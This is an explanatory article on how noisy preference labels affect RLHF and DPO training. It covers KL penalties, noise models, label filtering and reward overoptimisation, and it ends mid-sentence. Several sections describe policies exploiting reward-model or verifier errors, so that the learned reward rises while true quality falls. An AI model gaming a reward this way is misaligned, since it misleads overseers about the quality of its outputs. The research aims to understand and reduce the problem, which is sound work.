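# Regularisation and noisy preference labels in RLHF: why a stronger KL penalty may not help, and what has been tried instead

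## How wrong preference labels reach a fine-tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes language models on comparisons. A person, or another AI model acting as a judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label, and training on many thousands of labels pushes the model towards the kind of response that judges pick. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which nobody can write as a formula.

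Some preference labels are wrong. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before fine-tuning, and an obvious response to wrong labels is to strengthen that penalty. Whether this works depends on how a label affects training.

### From one label to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a forum post. Response A is accurate, response B leaves out the main point, and a tired annotator picks B.

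In the older of the two common pipelines, this label first goes into a reward model, a network that gives any response a score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure for language models at OpenAI, with labellers choosing the best of four responses. Later work mostly uses pairs and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

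P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Judges should pick A half the time when the margin is zero and about 88 per cent of the time when it is 2. To fit the scores, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset. The mistaken label names B as the chosen response, so it pushes B's score up and A's score down. One such label among thousands may have little effect, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

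The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π over responses. The algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model that fine-tuning starts from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the new policy π generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised.

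This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response y to prompt x is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. If mistaken labels have left response B's reward one point above response A's, then with β = 1 the odds of B over A become 2.7 times what they were in the reference policy. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and with β = 10 it is 1.1. A larger β shrinks the shift towards B but does not remove or reverse it.

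Rafailov and colleagues then turned the formula round. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the policy: up to a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, it equals β log(π/π_ref). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model removes the need for a separate reward model. The result is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels with the loss

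−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

DPO has no separate penalty term. Its implied margin is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. To reach a margin of 2 on some pair, that difference has to grow to 20 if β is 0.1, but only to 4 if β is 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit each label, right or wrong, with less movement from the reference model.

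The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight, which is close to one when the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label and close to zero when the model's ranking matches the label. This is sensible if the labels are right, but a wrong label gets a large weight when the model has the pair in the correct order. The reward model's loss weights pairs in the same way.

### Where the wrong labels come from

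Some wrong labels are simple mistakes by annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and seems to have read it carelessly the first time.

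When two outputs are close in quality, it is harder to call a label wrong. Ziegler and colleagues noted that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially between similar outputs, and pairs sampled from a single model are often similar. On four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 46 per cent of summaries.

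Annotators also disagree because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets and found clear disagreement over the better response on about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They attributed most of it to different tastes in length, format or complexity, or to ambiguous prompts. In such cases, the minority vote is not an error in the ordinary sense. Most training data hides this disagreement because the major public preference datasets use one annotator per pair or merge several votes into one label, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out.

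AI judges have their own biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested three models of the time on pairs of very similar answers, shown in both orders. The most consistent, GPT-4, gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 per cent of cases. Two of the three also nearly always preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list. Those models are long out of date, but newer measurements show that judges still differ widely.

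### How common they are

Much of this discussion started with the figure that 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels are noisy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives this range and defines a noisy label as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. The range comes from earlier work, including noise rates of 19 to 37 per cent for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chat assistants, and 21 to 37 per cent for labels made by reward models.

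The human figure measures how often two labellers disagreed, not how often they were wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute it to crowd workers, but the MT-Bench study used 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students. Pairs of them agreed 81 per cent of the time without ties and 63 per cent with ties, which gives disagreement rates of 19 and 37 per cent. Neither label in a pair can be assumed correct. If both labellers erred independently and equally often, 19 per cent disagreement would mean that each was wrong about 11 per cent of the time. The range therefore describes disagreement with a chosen standard, and changing the standard can nearly halve the figure.

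More recent measurements vary even more widely. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 AI judges on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. On average, the judges matched the reference labels 66.5 per cent of the time and each other 74 per cent of the time. If the reference labels are right, about a third of the verdicts were wrong. But when two judges picked different winners, they still agreed in 85.9 per cent of comparisons on which response had more of a particular quality, such as detail or clarity. Much of their disagreement was therefore over how to weigh the qualities. On factual accuracy, though, judges who picked different winners agreed only 64 per cent of the time, and where they disagreed, one of them was presumably mistaken.

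Pan and colleagues used software that flags suspicious labels and got estimates ranging from 1.4 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF to 39 per cent for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and 48 per cent for SHP, another human-labelled set. These estimates should not be read as flip rates, because the method treats each record as a single response with a score, not as a pair. Also, if 48 per cent of SHP's pairs had been flipped at random, any model would disagree with at least 48 per cent of the labels, but the table in Gao and colleagues' paper lists a reward model that disagrees with only 26 per cent.

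Asking the same person twice is a cleaner test, since it removes differences of taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own queries and repeated the comparisons three days later. They picked the same response again in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called the response "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even an annotator's own earlier choice should not be treated as fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistency in larger datasets. When one annotator rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

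This evidence doesn't give developers a flip rate they can look up, which is a problem for corrections such as label smoothing that work best when the rate is known. It does make rates from about 10 to 40 per cent worth testing.

### Three models of noise

To control the noise in their experiments, researchers commonly use a gold reward, a score they treat as the truth, to label every pair of responses, and then corrupt the labels. Gao and colleagues defined three ways to corrupt them. Here Δ is the gap in gold reward between the better and the worse response.

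Under uniform random flips, every label has the same chance ε of reversal, whatever the pair. This stands for slips.

In the second model, a label is flipped with probability σ(−Δ/γ), so flips are more common when the gap Δ between the two responses is small. The temperature γ controls the overall flip rate.

The third adds Gaussian error with standard deviation δ to each response's gold reward, then labels the response with the higher corrupted score as preferred. The chance of a flip is Φ(−Δ/(√2 δ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This represents labels from an imperfect reward model or AI judge.

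| Noise model | Flip chance at Δ = 0.5 | at Δ = 1 | at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ε = 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Close pairs, γ = 1 | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Gaussian score error, δ = 1 | 36% | 24% | 2% |

With γ = 1, the second row is the Bradley–Terry model applied to the gold reward, so the labels contain exactly the randomness built into the reward model's formula. In Gao and colleagues' summarisation data, a γ of 0.9 produced a noise rate of 20 per cent. Two datasets can therefore both have 20 per cent noise while only the one with uniform flips violates the model's assumptions. Gaussian errors produce a similar pattern to the second row, but they can be harder to remove by relabelling. If the error is fixed for each response rather than varying each time it is scored, asking the same scorer again repeats the mistake.

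Real labels look more like the second and third noise models than the first. The people who repeated their judgements changed them most often when their preference was slight, and in the MT-Bench study agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as the difference in quality between the compared language models grew. But none of the three noise models includes systematic bias. A judge who favours long answers errs in the same direction every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than more consistent ones. More data does not average out this kind of bias, and results from simulated noise may not carry over to it.

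### Label noise, reward error and overoptimisation

Discussions of "noisy RLHF" often conflate three problems that call for different remedies. Label noise means that some labels in the preference data disagree with the judgement that training is meant to capture. Reward-model error is any gap between the learned reward and the gold reward. Flipped labels can cause it, as can a small dataset or a response unlike any the annotators saw. Overoptimisation occurs during policy training, when the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

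Wrong labels and reward model errors can occur separately. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a gold reward model supplied the labels instead of people, so there were no annotator mistakes. The gold score still rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the rise as roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Clean labels did not prevent overoptimisation, because the reward model learned from a finite sample and had errors the policy could exploit. Conversely, if 20 per cent of the labels in a very large dataset are flipped uniformly at random, the better response still wins most comparisons, and a reward model can learn the right order from them.

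DPO is also affected, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the gold reward and found that the same type of curve fitted DPO and related methods. In these methods, the reward error is in the policy's own probabilities.

### Why a KL penalty looked like the answer

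Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, a reason Rafailov and colleagues repeat. The reward model learned from responses close to the reference policy, so its scores are less reliable further away.

A second argument for a stronger penalty comes from probability theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the optimal policy as an updated belief, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Raising β weakens the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that a strong penalty gives a modest update, which suits someone who only partly trusts the reward. That seems clearly appropriate if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

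The first argument concerns reward errors far from the data, which staying close to the reference policy helps to avoid. A flipped label is an error in the data, often on responses that the reference policy produced, so staying close does not avoid it. The second argument does apply to flipped labels, but β discounts the correct labels by the same factor as the wrong ones.

Lambert notes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, often drop the KL penalty by setting β to zero. A program can often check the answers in this kind of training, and Lambert considers rewards based on such checks much less prone to overoptimisation. The argument for a penalty therefore applies mainly to rewards learned from preferences.

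"Protection" can also mean two things. In the weaker sense, fine-tuning on bad labels should leave the model no worse than the reference policy. A large enough β guarantees this because the policy then barely moves, but it also barely improves. In the stronger sense, the model should recover what it would have gained from clean labels. Gao and colleagues applied DPO at β = 0.5 to a model with 770 million parameters. With 45 per cent of the labels wrong, the fine-tuned model still beat its starting point in more than half of comparisons, and it fell below half only when the labels were random. It therefore hardly needed protection in the weaker sense. It still lost a great deal of the potential gain, because at noise rates above 40 per cent a further ten points of noise could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. A stronger penalty would have to recover those points to protect the model in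 the stronger sense.

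## What happened when the KL penalty was strengthened

To test whether a stronger KL penalty compensates for noisy labels, Gao and colleagues corrupted a known share of the preference labels, trained a model on them, and repeated the training with a stronger penalty. The stronger penalty generally did not recover the lost quality, and in some cases it reduced quality further. Other researchers have varied the penalty with different kinds of error and found that a stronger one helped when the policy would otherwise have drifted too far from the reference model.

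### The direct test

The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. The policy was T5-Large, and the gold reward came from T5-XXL, a much larger network with 11 billion parameters. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses from the reference policy and grouped them at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold reward and made 5 to 50 per cent of the labels wrong, using one of the three noise models at a time.

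The team trained with DPO at β = 0.5 and measured the win rate, which is the share of held-out prompts on which the fine-tuned model's response had a higher gold reward than the reference policy's. They used the same gold reward to create the labels and evaluate the results, so a low win rate could not come from annotators and judges having different preferences. They repeated the noise experiments five to ten times with different random seeds.

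The paper's abstract reports only the steepest decline, a 30-point drop in win rate for a ten-point increase in noise. Drops of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40 per cent noise. Below 30 per cent, a ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points.

Simple arithmetic makes this shape plausible. If labels are flipped uniformly at rate ε, the better response wins a share 1 − ε of its comparisons and loses ε, so its lead is 1 − 2ε. Going from 10 to 20 per cent noise cuts the lead from 0.8 to 0.6, whereas going from 40 to 50 per cent removes the remaining 0.2. A developer who reduces a dataset's noise from 25 to 15 per cent should therefore expect to gain less than ten points, not 30.

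The three noise models did about the same harm at equal flip rates. This is a little surprising, because uniform flips can reverse the preference between two responses that differ greatly in quality, while flips on close pairs only reverse small differences.

Gao and colleagues then varied β, the weight on the KL penalty. A larger β generally failed to reduce the harm from noisy labels. On the summarisation task it lowered the win rate, both when labels were flipped uniformly and when they were flipped on close pairs.

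This is strong evidence for the setting Gao and colleagues studied, because they controlled the flip rate and could measure the true result, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF in general. Raising β in DPO is not quite the same as raising the penalty in PPO, because β also sets how far the policy must move to reach a given margin. The starting value of 0.5 was also fairly high. Some later experiments with flipped labels used 0.01, and an increase from there might have a different effect. Gao and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to PPO and to other language models, since the methods optimise essentially the same objective, but they had not tested this.

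### Dropout and filtering

The same experiments also tested dropout, another general-purpose regulariser. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise single examples, including mislabelled ones. Win rates fell significantly when Gao and colleagues raised the dropout rate above its usual 0.1. Neither dropout nor the KL penalty uses any information about which labels are likely to be wrong, so both also weaken what the model learns from correct labels.

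Filtering does use such information. Gao and colleagues gave each pair a confidence of σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap in gold reward between its two responses, and trained only on pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, for example, keeps pairs with a gap of at least 1.39. The filter used the size of the gap, not whether the recorded label agreed with the gold reward, so it could reduce the noise rate only if wrong labels were more common among close pairs.

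In the summarisation data with 30 per cent noise, Gao and colleagues' settings (γ = 1.75 and δ = 2.90) imply the following chances of a wrong label for a pair that only just passes the threshold:

| Confidence threshold | Smallest gap kept | Uniform flips | Close pairs | Gaussian score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no filter) | 0 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 30% | 44% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 30% | 31% | 37% |
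| 0.9 | 2.20 | 30% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 30% | 7% | 13% |

Pairs with larger gaps are even less likely to be mislabelled under the last two noise models. The training results followed the same pattern. Filtering did not help against uniform flips, because the noise rate among the remaining pairs stayed the same. Against the other two kinds of noise, a threshold of about 0.8 improved the win rate on both tasks at every noise rate, although it discarded more than half of the pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and lowered performance in every setting.

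This is a best case for filtering, because the confidence came from the gold reward. Developers don't have the gold reward, and if they did, they could correct every label instead. In practice, the confidence has to come from an imperfect reward model, perhaps one trained on the same noisy labels, which may assign the highest confidence to mislabelled pairs it has memorised. Still, discarding half of the data helped where a larger β did not, so the lost quality was at least partly recoverable.

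### Newer and larger models

Two later papers tested new losses on flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about twice as many parameters as T5-Large, using 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback and β = 0.01. With 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels flipped at random, a model trained with the new loss beat one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels 53 to 55 per cent of the time. A change to the loss could therefore make up for this much noise, but the result doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would.

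*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes experiments in which the chance of a preference label being flipped depended on the pair of responses. Among the methods compared, DPO and SimPO lost performance fastest as flips became more common. Of the two, only DPO has a reference policy in its loss, which hints that its tie to that policy gives little protection, but the evidence is weak because the losses differ in other ways too. Performance also fell more sharply on a dataset with larger quality gaps between responses, which suggests that the size of the drop does not depend on the flip rate alone.

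Indirect evidence also suggests that DPO can withstand poor labels. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) used sums of three to six terms that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had solved correctly in every attempt. The model judged which of its own correct solutions were better, and DPO then trained it on the best and worst. On sums, the model's judgements had only a weak positive correlation with those of a stronger judge.

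DPO training on the poor labels raised the share of a harder set of sums that the model solved from 10.6 to 13.6 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions, without preference labels, reached 14.6 per cent.

The same team's results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, suggest that DPO's implicit KL constraint to the reference policy may limit such damage. Accuracy was 67.8 per cent before training and 67.7 per cent after DPO training on random preference labels. A ranking method without a KL constraint fell to 64.6 per cent on random labels and to 55.4 per cent on the model's own judgements. Hiss and colleagues consider the KL constraint a plausible reason for the difference, although the two methods also use different losses.

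A strong penalty also makes sense only if the reference policy is worth staying close to. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the best β shrank as the reference policy was trained on more low-quality data. When all of that data was low-quality, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. This noise is in the reference policy, not in the preference labels, but a project with a small budget may well have both, which would give it one reason to raise β and another to lower it.

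None of these studies uses a larger model to repeat Gao and colleagues' test of several β values at several flip rates. The evidence for the negative DPO result therefore still comes mainly from a model with 770 million parameters.

### When the labels are correct

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varied the penalty in PPO, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Here the gold score depended on the policy's distance from its starting point in a regular way:

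gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b describe the reward model and vary with its size and training data. The curve rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but the score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. β only determined where on the curve a run ended up, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have produced an equally good model.

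A KL penalty can still be useful because it is a convenient way to hold a policy short of the point where gold reward peaks and begins to decline. But choosing β, like choosing when to stop training, requires knowing where that peak is, and a developer without a gold reward does not know this.

At the same KL distance, penalised runs achieved a higher learned reward with no measurable gain in the gold score. Someone who watched only the learned reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had improved the model. For this reason, the OpenAI researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes between updates, and for reasons they could not explain, this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

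It is unclear how far this applies to wrong labels, because these experiments had none. The researchers had tried drawing labels at random from the gold model's preference probabilities, which would have introduced mistakes on close pairs, but the results were noisier, so they always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. Flipped labels would presumably change a and b, but that doesn't settle whether the penalty would then do more than move a run along the new curve. Coste and colleagues addressed that question with a PPO sweep at 25 per cent label noise as part of their work on reward ensembles.

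The same paper includes a simple model of random error. If the learned reward equals the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, then the expected gain in gold reward is the gain in learned reward multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the gold reward and the error in the learned reward have equal variances, half of every gain in the learned reward is real. Under this model, the gold reward rises more slowly than the learned reward but never falls, so the decline in the experiments must have involved errors of some other kind.

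### Different values of β in DPO

DPO and related methods show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares seven values of β on the TL;DR task, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments used the dataset's existing preference labels without flipping any, so the labels contain an unknown but constant amount of noise.

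Win rates were highest at a moderate distance from the reference policy. Many runs with a weak constraint did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. A larger β would have improved their final result. But tightening the constraint too far also lowered performance, because the policy could no longer learn enough.

This pattern could explain why a larger β did not help Gao and colleagues. At their default of 0.5, the policy may already have been close to the peak, or on the side where a tight constraint limits learning. This is a conjecture, because the same β allows different amounts of movement in different models and tasks. For the same reason, a sweep on one small model cannot establish that a stronger penalty never helps.

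The shape of the loss also mattered. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin is. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so overshooting the target raises the loss. At the same β, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation.

The smaller the KL budget, the more closely the policy's implied reward followed response length. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features of the data. If annotators tend to favour long answers by mistake, a stronger penalty could make the model's behaviour depend more on that mistake, even while limiting the total change. None of the experiments tested this with controlled labels.

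The paper also gives a small example of the effect of contradictory labels. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contains one label ranking A above B and one ranking B above A, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the new policy also gives A and B equal probability. The new policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could give both a probability near zero and C a probability near one, even though no annotator has compared C with anything. The loss is the same in both cases for every β, because β multiplies a difference that is zero. DPO does not directly penalise the policy for moving to C, because its KL penalty is part of the loss on labelled pairs.

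### A penalty against a faulty answer checker

Verifiers, the programs that check answers in reinforcement learning, can also be wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, built a case small enough to calculate every probability exactly, with 64 single-digit multiplication problems, 100 possible answers to each, and a transformer with 101,706 parameters. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

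At the start, the model gave the correct answer 44 per cent of the time, and about 13 per cent of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, reinforcement learning mostly eliminated these answers. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent and left wrong answers at exactly their original share of accepted answers.

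This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β). The correct answer and the accepted wrong answer have the same reward, so they get the same weight and the odds between them don't change. If wrong answers make up 12.8 per cent of accepted answers on average, accuracy cannot go above 87.2 per cent, even if the model gives only accepted answers.

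Training with little or no KL penalty can work better because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem but rejects it on 63 others, the rejections make the model less likely to give that answer on any problem. A strong penalty prevents this correction.

The result changes if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on every problem, because no rejections then push that answer's share down. At one of the higher learning rates, the wrong answer's share of accepted answers rose by 60 percentage points on average. A penalty that held the share at its original level would be valuable there. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. They consider this compatible with the KL comparison in Ackermann and colleagues'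 study of gradient regularisation.

This experiment is only indirectly relevant to preference labels. The verifier makes the same mistake every time, while correct labels on similar pairs may offset a random flip. The model is also tiny, and Li and colleagues deliberately included the wrong answers in its earlier training. But the verifier's errors, like many flipped labels, concern responses that the reference policy already produces.

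### Training without the penalty

The recent reasoning models that Lambert describes drop the KL term. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues used PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL term. Yu and colleagues removed the term from training on long chains of reasoning and argued that a large departure from the initial model is acceptable if it improves reasoning.

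These successes are weak evidence about noisy preferences, because a rule that checks a final answer is not affected by annotators' mistakes or differences in taste. The developers also wanted their models to reason in ways that the reference policy seldom did, which makes a penalty more harmful. Neither condition necessarily holds when a model learns tone or helpfulness from human comparisons.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that overoptimisation remains a problem when the reward is learned. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on dialogue prompts with no explicit KL penalty, using a reward model that agreed with a separate evaluation model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. With GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, the evaluation score peaked at 1.27 above its starting value, by which point the learned reward had risen by 2.80 on its own scale. The evaluation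 score then fell as the policy moved further from the initial model.

Wang and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. Their experiments do not test that description, because they set the penalty to zero in every run. The results therefore cannot show whether a penalty would have raised the peak or only stopped the policy near it.

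## What a KL penalty does to a reward learned from flipped labels

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty divides every reward learned from the labels by β. Changing β therefore changes how much probability the favoured response gains, but the labels still determine which of two responses is favoured. A larger β can do harm even when the reward favours the right response, because it further weakens preferences that random flips have already weakened in much the same way.

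### One pair with many labels

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and careful judges would pick the better one 90 per cent of the time. Random errors then reverse 30 per cent of the labels. A label favours the better response if a judge picked it and the label survived, or if a judge picked the other response and the label flipped:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Given enough labels on the pair, the DPO and reward-model losses are both lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the recorded preference. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) use this in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* to work out how flips shift DPO's solution. If q is the share of labels that favour the better response, the fitted margin is log(q/(1 − q)). With clean labels, q is 0.9 and the margin is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Flips lower q to 0.66,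 and the margin falls to log(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66.

The better response then gets a probability of σ(margin/β):

| β | Clean labels | 30 per cent flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 79% |
| 1 | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |

The flipped labels weaken the policy's preference for the better response. At β = 1, the policy produces that response 66 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent. Raising β to 2 reduces this to about 58 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, a developer would have to lower β to 0.30.

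The same thing happens to every pair. If η is the true preference and ε the flip rate, then

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½)

The better response keeps its lead as long as ε is below one half, but the flips limit how large a margin can get. At ε = 0.3, no pair can have a fitted margin above log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, however obvious the choice is, so the clearest preferences lose the most:

| True preference | Clean margin | Recorded preference | Fitted margin | β that restores the clean result at β = 1 |
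|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 58% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 70% | 0.83 | 0.18 |

No single β corrects all of these pairs. Correcting them all requires a loss that includes the flip rate, as loss correction does.

Uniform flips also make the recorded preferences inconsistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a model that scores responses, A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Suppose the true margins are 2.20 for A over B and for B over C, and so 4.39 for A over C. After 30 per cent flips, the log-odds are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.82, but scores could fit all three only if the last were 1.33. A larger network does not remove the conflict. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise is a margin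 of 0.50 between neighbours and 1.01 between A and C. The ranking is unchanged, but with equal reference probabilities and β = 1, A's probability falls from 89 to 51 per cent.

Flips on close pairs are simpler to analyse. The probability of the recorded preference is σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the gap in gold reward and γ is the temperature. The fitted margin is Δ/γ, and the policy's log-odds shift by Δ/(γβ), so doubling the temperature has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. In the summarisation data of Gao and colleagues, γ rose from 0.2 at 5 per cent noise to 1.75 at 30 per cent, which is equivalent to making β almost nine times as large.

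*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives the same relation for DPO, whose coefficient β equals the intended KL weight divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. A developer who wants a particular KL weight should therefore choose a smaller β when the annotators are noisier. However, preference labels alone are not enough to separate the KL weight from the noise scale.

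This may partly explain why a stronger penalty lowered the win rate on the summarisation task. Each pair in that task had only one label, so the calculation applies only if the model pooled the evidence from many similar pairs.

### When the recorded winner is the worse response

A larger β does help when the labels favour the wrong response. Suppose 60 per cent of careful judges prefer a short answer to a long one, but hurried judges are biased towards length. Errors reverse 40 per cent of the votes for the short answer and only 10 per cent of the votes for the long one. The short answer then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 40 per cent of the recorded comparisons. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the policy's probability of choosing the short answer is 31 per cent at β = 0.5, 40 per cent at β = 1 and 45 per cent at β = 2. Raising β further moves this probability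 closer to 50 per cent, but never above it. With clean labels, it would be 60 per cent at β = 1.

Uniform flips can have the same result when labels are scarce. If the pair from the first example has only one label, that label is wrong 34 per cent of the time. Suppose a reward model memorises such labels and gives every recorded winner a margin of 2:

| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response's probability if the label is right | 88% | 73% |
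| If the label is wrong | 12% | 27% |
| Average, with 34 per cent of labels wrong | 62% | 57% |

Doubling β improves performance by 15 points on each mislabelled pair and reduces it by 15 points on each correctly labelled one. Most labels are correct, so average performance falls. Doubling β helps overall only if a mistake on a mislabelled pair does about twice as much harm as success on a correctly labelled pair does good.

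To save the first 15 points without losing the second, the penalty would have to be stronger on suspect pairs. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes doing this by giving each pair its own β, which depends partly on how reliable its label seems. That requires some evidence about individual labels.

### Why β does not bound drift in DPO

The table above assumes that the reward model stops at a margin of 2. DPO has no such stopping point when all the labels on a pair agree, because the recorded preference is then 100 per cent and its log-odds are infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the exact solution in this case gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. This always applies to a pair with a single label, and often to pairs with several. For example, if the true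 preference is 80 per cent, three labels will all agree about half the time.

The team demonstrated the problem with three possible responses, A, B and C, and one label per pair. The labels preferred A to both B and C, and B to C. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved nearly all the probability to A at every β they tried. If the labels on A had been wrong, the policy would have converged just as completely on a bad response.

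Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the older pipeline is less exposed to this problem. In practice, a reward model does not fit its labels perfectly, partly because developers regularise it. Its rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty in the second stage can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

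Language models are not trained to the exact solution, however, and β affects where training stops. Kruzhilov treats training on a pair as finished once the gradient falls below a small tolerance t. By then, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios has reached

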